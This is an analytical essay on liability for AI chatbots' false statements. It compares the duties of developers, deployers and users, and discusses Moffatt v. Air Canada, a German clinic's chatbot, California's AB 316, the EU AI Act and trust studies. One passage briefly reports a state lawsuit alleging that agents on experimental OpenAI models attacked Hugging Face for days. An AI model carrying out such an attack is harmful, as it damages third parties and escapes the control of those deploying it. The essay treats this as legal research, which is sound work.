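The roofing firm sees one sentence, and probably only if a customer passes it on. The developer has the training text, can ask the model the same question a thousand times, and can compare earlier versions of the model. It can also inspect the model's internal numbers, which a deployer that rents access over the internet generally cannot do. Henderson and colleagues describe research that found signs in those numbers of whether a statement was likely to be true, even when the model's answer was false. Using these signs doubled one model's score on a truthfulness test, though only to 65%.

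A rule that excuses developers for what they didn't know would give them a reason not to find out. Henderson and colleagues worry that companies might deliberately build opaque systems so that nobody can prove what they knew. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on physical injuries that AI agents cause, predicts that developers will make a related excuse, claiming that a harm was unforeseeable because the chain of events inside the system was novel or obscure. It argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility.

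Still, the argument from information may justify less than full liability. A plaintiff whose case gets far enough already receives the developer's documents, and a court could go further and make the developer prove that it took care.

### What the victim would have to prove

The academic proposals agree that developers should sometimes pay, but they differ on what a victim must show.

*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) works within existing libel law and offers victims two routes, one of which begins with a complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* gives the example of a hypothetical man, R.R., who tells an AI company that its program attributes quotations to real publications that never printed them, and that no record exists of the federal prosecution it describes. An employee then knows that the claims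 are false, or very likely false. Without retraining the model, the company can add software that checks finished answers against a list of known falsehoods and blocks the matches. If it does nothing and the program keeps producing the claims, the company has the knowledge or recklessness that even a public figure must prove in a libel suit.

Volokh compares the company to a newspaper that ignores a warning. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), nobody at a newspaper listened to available tapes that supported the plaintiff's side, and the Supreme Court held that this could support a finding of actual malice. Volokh admits that blocking software would suppress some harmless answers and miss some reworded falsehoods, and asks only for reasonable steps. If a credible source really did make the allegation, Volokh is inclined not to require the company to investigate who is right.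 That exception would cover some cases of variant (a), the false web page, but not variant (d), the invented lawsuit.

Notice comes too late if a customer has already hired someone else, and a firm can't complain about an answer it has never seen. Volokh's other route to liability is therefore negligent design. The victim would point to a precaution the developer could reasonably have taken, such as checking that quotations exist, or leaving out quotation marks when the model can't be relied on to quote accurately. Volokh concedes that lay jurors would have to judge which designs were feasible, as they already do with cars and medicines. According to Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, the tort scholar John Goldberg found the analysis mostly persuasive but considered the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim" than Volokh did.

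Henderson and colleagues doubt that existing law can adequately hold developers responsible for their models' false statements. Courts usually want proof that the defendant knew about a particular falsehood, and general knowledge that a model makes mistakes may not be enough. A company that corrects its model by hand may also create evidence of what it knew. They would therefore drop the state-of-mind requirement and ask whether the developer followed standard practices for reducing false statements. A company that did would have a safe harbour from liability. These practices include human feedback, a procedure for removing persistent errors, limits on sensitive subjects, and not using a purely generative tool to report what is on the internet. They reject strict liability because it might shut down the industry.

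Ayres and Balkin (2024) offer a more general theory in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that libel law considers a speaker's state of mind because people who fear a lawsuit will censor themselves, and that the law accepts some uncompensated harm to protect their freedom. A program has no such fear or freedom, so Ayres and Balkin hold the people and companies behind it to an objective standard of care. They treat the program as an agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, and argue that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing an employee with software.

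For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test, filter, update, warn, and anticipate users who set out to defame someone. If different companies pre-train, adapt and host the model, each would owe a duty that matches its role.

The proposals give different answers when a chatbot invents a bribery conviction for a sitting governor and nobody has yet complained. The governor loses on Volokh's account because no employee knew the statement was false. The governor wins under Henderson and colleagues' test if the developer skipped a standard precaution, and under Ayres and Balkin's if a reasonable developer would have done more, even if every competitor was equally lax. American negligence law already takes the stricter view of industry custom. In 1932 Learned Hand's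 court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them.

*Sullivan* is the constitutional obstacle to both alternatives, and no state can repeal it. Volokh thinks AI output deserves the same free-speech protection as a newspaper. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interest in receiving information has never excused a publisher who defames someone with actual malice, so it can't justify asking about a state of mind that software doesn't have. A court would have to settle this. The roofing firm can largely ignore the dispute, because a private plaintiff generally needs to prove only negligence, and all of these authors would assess that by looking at how the developer designed the model.

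Ayres and Balkin limited their premise to the AI systems of 2024. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) pointed to experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. They proposed factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. They still aim to attribute the conduct to someone, without making AI systems legal persons.

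### California's AB 316

Developers might instead blame the AI system. In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 316 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026 as California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under this law, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

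The section leaves every other defence open and expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The roofing firm would still have to prove a false statement, publication and negligence. In variant (d) the developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model made up the lawsuit on its own, but it could still argue that no reasonable precaution would have caught the error, or that the deployer caused it by instructing the model always to give an answer.

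The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) names defamation among the bill's intended targets, calls the bill "largely preemptive" and says that nobody had tested the defence in court. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had used the defence successfully, though Air Canada had tried a similar one before a Canadian tribunal and lost. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that the bill would amount to strict liability. The bill's list of preserved defences, which the Senate clarified in September 2025, answers most of that objection.

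It is still hard to tell a forbidden argument from a permitted one. A defence lawyer may not argue that "the model did it by itself" but may argue that "nobody could have foreseen that the model would do it". The same evidence could support both arguments. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

No published ruling appears to have applied the section during 2026. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in a case that may raise similar issues, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July. The state's lawyers dismiss talk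 of "rogue" AI and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit concerns a cyberattack and relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so it would give only indirect guidance on false statements.

### Uses the developer did not choose

Negligence law requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of accident, not the exact one. A general-purpose developer can object that it doesn't know what people will do with its model and never planned for, say, a home-repair website to vet roofers with it. But any developer can foresee that people will ask about named people and businesses.

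The objection is stronger when the way an output is used changes its meaning. Henderson and colleagues contrast the prompt "What crimes has Brian Lee committed?" with a request for a story about a robber called Brian Lee. A false answer to the question is a false statement of fact, but the story is fiction. If the user later posts the story as news, the user, not the developer, has defamed Lee.

A proposal published by the James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, would make an AI provider answerable for a defamatory invention only if several conditions are met, including that it failed to act within a reasonable time after a complaint. This would protect developers from liability for falsehoods nobody had reported to them, but it would also remove Volokh's negligent-design route, and with it any remedy for harm done before the first complaint. The institute's *AI, Free Speech,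 and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) also describes a developer's choices of data, fine-tuning and guardrails as speech decisions. That may be right, but the argument is awkward for a developer because it likens the developer to a publisher, and libel law holds publishers responsible.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run the model. Others can then retrain it, remove its tendency to abstain and offer the result to the public. Henderson and colleagues cite a researcher who fine-tuned a model on hate speech from the forum 4chan and set it to post there automatically. They think that the more a third party modifies a system, the more sense it makes to hold that party liable, though the original developer might still be negligent if it could reasonably have guarded against the manipulation.

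Volokh's blocking remedy mostly fails when people run copies of the model on their own computers. A developer that receives R.R.'s complaint can filter answers on its own servers, but it can't reach those copies, so the duty to block would have to fall on whoever runs them. The developer still controls the state of the model on the day of release, and Ayres and Balkin's division of duties by role suits this situation better than a rule based on notice. AB 316 also covers those who "modified" a system, so a person who retrained the model can't blame its autonomy either.

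Finding out who caused a falsehood may be easier with an open model than with a closed one, because the victim's expert can download the original and compare it with the altered version. Suppose the altered model invents the roofing lawsuit in 45 of 100 trials. If the original does so in 40, the alteration hardly mattered, but if the original does so in only one, the person who altered it is the obvious defendant. That person may have no money to pay damages, however, and the developer may be a volunteer project with none either.

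### True answers that the model withholds

The most serious objection to holding developers responsible is the fear that liability would keep true accusations from homeowners, which also supports the bad-inputs defence. Henderson and colleagues point out that training a model to speak only well of people is far easier than training it to be accurate. Software can already detect a negative tone very reliably, but not falsehood. A developer afraid of libel suits might therefore train its model to avoid saying anything negative, and the model would then omit crimes by historical figures or the record of a sexual predator.

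How likely a developer is to stop answering risky questions depends on the liability rule. Suppose a developer earns two cents from an answer, and one answer in 10,000 about lawsuits contains a false accusation that costs $50,000 in damages. If the developer must pay every time, its expected cost is $5 an answer, and it will stop answering such questions. If it pays only when it has been careless, a careful developer owes nothing and can go on answering. Uncertainty about what jurors will call careless still gives developers some reason to refuse, which is the best argument for Henderson and colleagues' safe harbour.

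Complaints can also be abused. A roofer whom the attorney general really is suing has a strong reason to tell the developer that the story is false. Henderson and colleagues note that copyright holders have misused takedown procedures, and that people have forged court judgments to get true information removed from the internet. Volokh's exception for credible sources reduces the danger, because the developer could keep repeating what the attorney general announced. A developer that receives thousands of complaints may still give in to them all, as the court in *Zeran* feared online services would.

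## The view that the deployer answers for what its product tells people

Much of the case against the deployer rests on its knowledge of how people will use the answers. A developer that sells access to a model for every purpose knows little about roofers, while a company that puts the model on a home-repair website knows that people will ask about them, because it built the site for homeowners.

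Suppose the chatbot in the roofing example belongs to such a website, which rents its model from a large developer. The website chose to let the chatbot discuss named firms instead of limiting it to topics such as gutters and shingles. It wrote the standing instructions, which may tell the model never to leave a customer without an answer. It also connected the documents that the software searches, set any decoding options the model still offers, and decided whether a reply shows its sources and their dates. The reply appears under the website's name, which is partly why the homeowner believes it.

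A business is already responsible for what its staff tell customers. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) make much the same agency argument as Ayres and Balkin, but apply it to whoever deploys the software. They worry that if companies could blame faulty software, they would have another reason, besides cost, to replace their clerks with it. A shop can't disown what temporary agency staff tell its customers on the grounds that it didn't train them, and the same reasoning applies to a deployer that didn't train its model.

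### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The founding example of this view is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision in a dispute over a few hundred Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the policy did not allow claims after travel.

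Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The employee also pointed out the link, and the airline still refused to pay.

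Air Canada told the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The words about a separate entity are Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though Schneier and Sanders, like many others, quote them as the airline's own. Rivers saw the chatbot as part of the website, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

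Moffatt had not named a legal claim, so Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. In Canada this requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a loss. The duty came from the relationship between a company and its customer. The reliance was reasonable because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. The reasoning on carelessness is thin. In practice, the wrong answer was enough for Rivers to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. Nobody examined how the airline had tested the chatbot, and the airline offered no information about what kind of chatbot it was.

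Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, which with interest and fees made $812.02. (The decision contains two slips of addition. Without them, the damages would have been $20 higher.)

This decision is weak authority. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the airline relied on contract terms that it never filed. In an email to fellow academics, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected it to be the first of many. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If it worked from a script, the mistake was the airline's own wording, and the case did not involve a model inventing something that nobody at the company wrote.

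### The clinic whose chatbot invented qualifications

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, decided a case of that kind on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. According to the judgment, which the association has published, the chatbot on Aesthetify's website answered three questions in April 2025 about the company's two managing directors, who practise there as doctors. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then specialists in aesthetic medicine, then specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

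Aesthetify said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's web pages and answers to common questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false claim about the two directors. The website had at some point advertised that other doctors at the clinic held specialist titles. The chatbot may therefore have given the directors their colleagues' qualifications, much as in variant (b) of the roofing example, but the court did not need to decide whether it had.

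The clinic argued that the software worked autonomously from probabilities, that nobody controlled the individual answers, and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the error. The judges accepted most of this but thought it irrelevant, because the clinic had chosen to run the chatbot and could set limits for it. After the association's warning letter, the clinic had the chatbot switched off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from replies. The false answers stopped, which the judges took as proof of this control. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already held that a contract assembled entirely by software counted as the act of the company behind the software, and the Hamm judges saw no important difference in this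 case. They also rejected the idea that the chatbot was a third party whose wrongs the clinic had only a limited duty to watch for.

The quick repair shows that the clinic could suppress an error once it knew about it, but not that it could have predicted the error, so it proves less than the judges claimed. Their second argument addresses this gap and is better. Patients considering cosmetic surgery are bound to ask whether the doctors are specialists, a careful operator would expect a language model to get the answer wrong sometimes, and the clinic could easily have made the repair before launch. This argument would not cover a question that nobody could have expected. The judges also left open whether a clinic is responsible for replies that a user provokes with a slanted question.

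The court banned the three claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for violations, and ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 for the cost of the warning letter. The judgment was not final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS.

*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may be part of a trend in which courts in effect hold companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on the companies' own websites. It found no similar American decision as of June. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, takes the same position in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent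 as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Breaches of consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

American agency law might lead to a similar result for promises. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from Syracuse University, describes a chatbot that made up a discount code for a customer. The customer placed a large order and paid a deposit, but the owner cancelled the order and returned the money. The chatbot had no actual authority to grant discounts. Apparent authority, however, depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, and a business that puts a chatbot in its official customer-service window leads them to believe it can do a lot.

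In all of these examples, the deployer's product gave information about the deployer itself, and the harm fell on customers. Air Canada knew its own refund rules and Aesthetify knew its directors' qualifications, so both could easily have checked the answers. The roofing firm was not the website's customer. The homeowner is closer to Moffatt's position, but the website has no special knowledge of whether the attorney general is suing a roofer. The case for holding the deployer responsible is therefore weaker here, and it depends on what precautions the website could reasonably have taken.

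### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have been strictest with professionals who pass on false AI output under their own names, especially lawyers who cite nonexistent judgments. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It listed about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

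The penalties vary a good deal. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had discovered them. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

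These are punishments for breaking a lawyer's duties to the court, so they don't establish what a website owes a roofer. But they show that a professional gains little by blaming the software. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, and the judge, who never sees the chatbot, relies on the lawyer's signature. The Delaware decision also suggests that judges consider how much chance each person had to check, which matters for deployers that only pass a model on.

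### What the website could have done

There are four obvious precautions for the home-repair website, and they work on different variants of the false answer about the lawsuit.

| Precaution | (a) False web page | (b) Page about another firm | (c) Page out of date | (d) Invented claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from vetted documents | Works if the page isn't among them | Doesn't work | Works if someone keeps them current | Makes it rarer |
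| Check each claim against its citation | Doesn't work | Works if the check covers identity | Works if the check covers dates | Catches most |
| Block questions about named firms | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Offer a channel for corrections | Stops repeats | Stops repeats | Stops repeats | Stops repeats |

**Vetted documents.** The website could restrict the chatbot to the state's contractor licence records and the attorney general's announcements, so that a false blog post never reaches the model. But variants (b) and (c) start from accurate documents, and an official announcement about a firm with a similar name would pass any vetting. A clean collection also doesn't prevent invention, as Aesthetify discovered. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools built on retrieval hallucinated at rates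 of 17% to 33%. Those tools date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the tools tested were searching professionally edited legal databases, which are about as well vetted as documents get. The restriction would also deprive homeowners of a local newspaper's accurate report on a roofer whom no official has sued yet.

**Checking citations.** Software, usually a second model, can test whether the linked page supports each statement in a draft answer. This is the best defence against variant (d), because no page supports an invented lawsuit. It would probably have caught the summary about Wolf River Electric, if the company's complaint describes the linked sources correctly. Such gaps are common, at least in Google's search summaries. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, says these summaries contain facts that their cited sources do not support.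 The check does not help in variant (a), where the linked page does make the accusation. In (b) and (c), its value depends on what it compares. A check on the firm's name alone might accept the wrong firm, but also comparing the licence number or address would prevent this. A check that ignores dates will accept a two-year-old article as support for "is suing".

The checker makes mistakes too. Suppose the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month about named firms, and 200 contain an unsupported accusation. A checker that catches 90% of these misses 20. If it also wrongly rejects 2% of the sound answers, it blocks nearly 2,000 of them. A website loses less from these wrong rejections if it sends rejected answers to a human or replaces them with a bare link than if it shows nothing.

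A chatbot that refuses to discuss named firms can't libel them. But on a website about choosing a roofer, that refusal would make the chatbot much less useful and block every true warning about a firm. A narrower rule would block only answers about lawsuits and crimes, and give the homeowner a link to the attorney general's own list. The website should apply the rule to answers as well as questions, because a homeowner who asks "Is this firm any good?" hasn't mentioned a lawsuit. Word filters can also block true statements. Aesthetify's filter presumably stops its chatbot from mentioning the specialist titles that some of its other doctors really held.

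**Corrections.** A complaint lets the deployer prevent a repeat, and the fix depends on the cause. In (a) the deployer removes the page from its collection, in (b) it records that the two firms are different, and in (c) it adds the outcome of the case. In (d) there is no page to fix, so the deployer has to block the claim itself, with a list of known falsehoods like the one Volokh proposed for AI companies. The roofing firm can find the deployer, whose name is on the page, but may not know which model produced the answer. The CMA advises businesses to have someone with suitable experience review complaints regularly and to correct prompts quickly. Air Canada had a screenshot and an admission from its own staff, but still let the matter go to a tribunal. A correction on one website doesn't reach others that use the same model.

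Vetted documents and citation checks cover most of the problem, since vetted documents are strong in (a) and citation checks in (d). If the records include licence numbers and dates, they also deal with (b) and (c). None of this requires access to the model's internals, which matters for the first objection that deployers raise.

### What deployers can say in reply

A small company that rents a model over the internet cannot inspect it, retrain it or learn why it produced a sentence. Aesthetify stressed this in its defence, and the court was right to reject the argument for a chatbot that talks about its owner's business, because the clinic could have asked it the three obvious questions before patients did. Testing gets harder as the subject widens. If a state has 5,000 roofers, the website can test the chatbot on 200 of them and learn roughly how often it invents lawsuits, but not which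 of the other roofers it invents them about. The developer knows more about the model and can fix it for everyone at once, so in such cases there is good reason to hold the developer responsible too. *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, by the Canadian law firm Torys, notes that it may be hard to divide liability among the companies when weak design, poor training data and careless use all play a part.

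The developer's contract may also forbid some checks, such as probing the model for weaknesses or using a competitor's model to grade its answers. Whatever the contract does to divide the loss between the two companies, the roofing firm never agreed to it. The website did, and it could have chosen another supplier or a narrower use. The contract would be a better excuse if every developer imposed the same term, but the website could still compare the finished answer with the cited page, since that means checking its own product rather than the model.

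The most convincing objection is that some deployers pass on a model unchanged. A reseller such as OpenRouter doesn't decide that homeowners should use its models to vet roofers. If a reseller writes no instructions, connects no documents and lets customers see whose model they are using, it is more like a bookshop than a newspaper, and it seems fair to hold it liable, as a bookshop is, only after a warning. In the United States it may have a better Section 230 argument than the developer, because a sentence from another company's model looks more like information from somebody else, though no court seems to have decided this. The argument weakens as soon as the deployer's own instructions or documents help to make the sentence false, since *Roommates.com* withdrew protection for that sort of contribution.

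A reseller that hides the maker's name has a weaker case for avoiding responsibility. When a retailer sells another company's goods as its own, American product law has long treated it as the manufacturer. A customer who sees only the website's brand also has nobody else to trust. The European Union applies a similar rule to some AI systems.

### When a deployer becomes a provider in the European Union

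The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the "provider" of an AI system. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* covers anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Many companies that would ordinarily be called deployers are therefore providers under the Act. Aesthetify, which had a chatbot built and ran it on its own website, probably fits the definition, even though another company must have trained the underlying model.

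Article 25 deals with high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under the current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes over the provider's duties in three situations:

1. It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
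3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The website's answers about roofers would probably not be high-risk, however false they were. If the website adapted the same chatbot to rank applicants for jobs at roofing firms, the third rule would normally make the website the provider, even though the model had not changed, because the use matters more than the amount of engineering.

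The first provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. Under amendments in the consolidated text of July 2026, this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This partly addresses the small deployer's complaint that it can't see inside the model. However, the first provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a cautious developer has good reason to include that in its terms.

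The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build from them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains such a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is large enough, which roughly means that the retraining used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few deployers could afford that. But a far smaller change can make a model much more likely to invent accusations, as when a website retrains it on a few thousand sales conversations in which the assistant always has an answer. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that a change of that size complies with the Act. The original developer may not know about the change, and the website has no duty as a model provider to document it.

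## The view that warnings and the user's judgement limit liability

A company that could have prevented a false answer may still argue that the homeowner should not have believed it. The company warned on screen that the chatbot makes mistakes, and its terms of use included an instruction to check anything important. The homeowner chose the question and was the only person to receive the answer, which could spread only if the homeowner repeated it. On this view, neither the developer nor the deployer owes the roofing firm anything.

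The best version of the argument compares a chatbot's answer to a tip to the police. Someone who suspects that a neighbour is beating his children can report it without being sure, because the police will investigate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* applies the same reasoning to chatbots and calls it perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. A tentative answer is useful to people who check it, and companies would give fewer answers if they feared a lawsuit over every wrong one.

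Volokh still rejects the argument because the law protects tips only where there are safeguards against false ones. Prosecutors can charge a person who lies to the police, for example, and the accused eventually gets a hearing. But a roofer gets no such hearing when a homeowner quietly hires someone else. Volokh also expects many users to act on the first answer without checking it.

### Warnings and terms of use

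Terms of use are a contract between the company and the user. If the homeowner sues over a higher price or a broken leg, the terms may weaken the claim because the homeowner accepted them. But Volokh points out that they cannot waive the rights of the person defamed, and the roofing firm never accepted them.

A warning on the screen might change how readers understand an answer, but Volokh argues that libel law has long held people liable for accusations they admit may be wrong. A newspaper cannot avoid liability for calling John Smith a child molester by adding that the report might be inaccurate, still less by printing a general warning on its front page. Under the repetition rule, even a person who says they don't believe the accusation they are repeating can be liable. A label does help if it tells readers that the text is fiction or parody, but companies don't want to describe their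 research assistants that way.

The companies could answer that a newspaper's editors choose each accusation they print, while nobody at an AI company chooses what a chatbot says about a particular person. A general warning may therefore be the only one the company can give in advance. The Volokh Conspiracy concedes that there may be a policy reason to treat AI warnings differently from a newspaper's "rumor" label, though ordinary libel law does not seem to contain one. The companies' argument is weaker if software could have flagged the false statement, as a citation check often can.

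American courts have not settled whether warnings limit liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court counted ChatGPT's warnings in OpenAI's favour, while in Starbuck's case the Delaware Superior Court put off deciding the effect of Google's warnings until it had a fuller record. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* points out that lawsuits of this kind are moot if such warnings are enough to defeat liability.

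### Leading questions and repetition

The user most clearly shares the blame when they want a falsehood. The James Madison Institute article would release the company from liability if the user typed "Invent a scandal about" a named person or included the accusation in the question, but not if the user only asked what is known about that person.

The homeowner who asks "What is the lawsuit against this firm about?" falls between these examples. The question contains the false accusation, so under a strict reading of the institute's test the chatbot company would not be liable. Yet the homeowner may have confused two firms, or clicked on a suggestion in the search box, as Google's users could according to Wolf River Electric's complaint. A fairer test would be whether the user was trying to obtain a falsehood. Honest mistakes in questions are also easy to foresee, and a well-designed chatbot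 would answer that it can find no such lawsuit.

Google has argued that Robby Starbuck induced the false statements he is suing over, according to *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (Gülen, 2025). If a plaintiff extracts a libel with trick questions and nobody else sees it, the claim should fail for lack of publication. The argument doesn't help the defendant if a stranger asked an innocent question and received a similar answer.

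In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) would treat users who negligently spread a chatbot's falsehoods like incompetent journalists who relied on an unreliable source. That seems right for a homeowner who posts the invented lawsuit on a neighbourhood forum. But the roofing firm can lose business even if nobody repeats the claim. If 400 homeowners a year ask the chatbot about the firm and it mentions the lawsuit to one in twenty, those 20 may hire someone else without ever saying why.

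### How readers treat warnings and sources

Companies sometimes claim that no reasonable reader is misled by a chatbot, since everyone knows it makes mistakes. Researchers have tested some of this claim's assumptions.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment on 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI summaries on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Li and Aral told some participants that AI had produced the text and others that it came from ordinary search. People trusted the same text less, and were less willing to share it, when they thought AI had produced it. This result helps the companies, because it suggests that readers already discount AI answers to some degree.

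The experiment also tested reference links, with worse results for the companies. Links increased people's trust in the AI answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or broken and invented. Another group saw passages coloured by the model's confidence. This lowered trust whether the colours showed high or low confidence, so readers seem to have taken them as a reason to doubt the whole answer.

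Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured checking directly in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They paid 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw no citations, one or five, and for some participants the citations were drawn at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust further. The effect was small, and the published statistics imply that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

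Participants checked the citations on only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. Some of these checks may have been only a glance at a link, because moving the mouse over a citation displayed its web address. But the answers had no consequences for participants, and a homeowner about to spend $20,000 on a roof might take more care.

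The evidence on general warnings is weaker. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was none. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant. One participant took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI knew its limits, and trusted the AI more. Todkar is a high-school student, the sample was small and mostly highly educated, and asking people to rate the influence of a missing disclaimer is a poor measure. The study gives a reason to test warnings properly, but supports little beyond that.

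Other research is mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious, and others in which they often did not affect experienced users. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), only some ways of telling users about a model's uncertainty help them judge when to rely on it.

These results make it hard to argue that readers protect themselves by checking, though they don't show that warnings are useless. Companies may argue that citations let readers check an answer, but citations also make an answer more persuasive to readers who don't check it. A court could reply that the reasonable reader is a legal standard and may be more careful than the average person. But libel law has never expected newspaper readers to investigate a story before they believe it.

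A more basic difficulty is that a false accusation can do harm even when the reader heeds the warning. Suppose two roofers quote the same price, an AI model falsely reports a lawsuit against one of them, and the homeowner takes the warning so seriously that they put the chance of a real lawsuit at only 10%. If hiring a dishonest roofer would cost $5,000, the accusation adds an expected cost of $500 to that firm's quote and nothing to the other. The homeowner understands the warning, reasons correctly and hires the other roofer. Volokh makes a similar point about a doctor whom a chatbot falsely links to malpractice, since a patient with plenty of other doctors to choose from has little reason to check the claim. The Delaware court noted that its state's law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

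### Free speech

Companies can also argue that the First Amendment limits what courts may do about false answers. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held that the amendment applies to libel judgments, even when one private party sues another, because a judgment is an exercise of state power. It is disputed whether the amendment also protects text that a program composed, and whose speech that text would be.

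The Volokh Conspiracy treats a chatbot's answers as indirectly the developer's speech, because the developer tries to make them reliable, much as a newspaper's founder tries to provide reliable reporting. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue that the answers can reflect the choices of users as well as developers. Both arguments also rely on the public's interest in receiving speech. American courts have protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for that reason, so a chatbot's answers might be protected even though it has no self to express.

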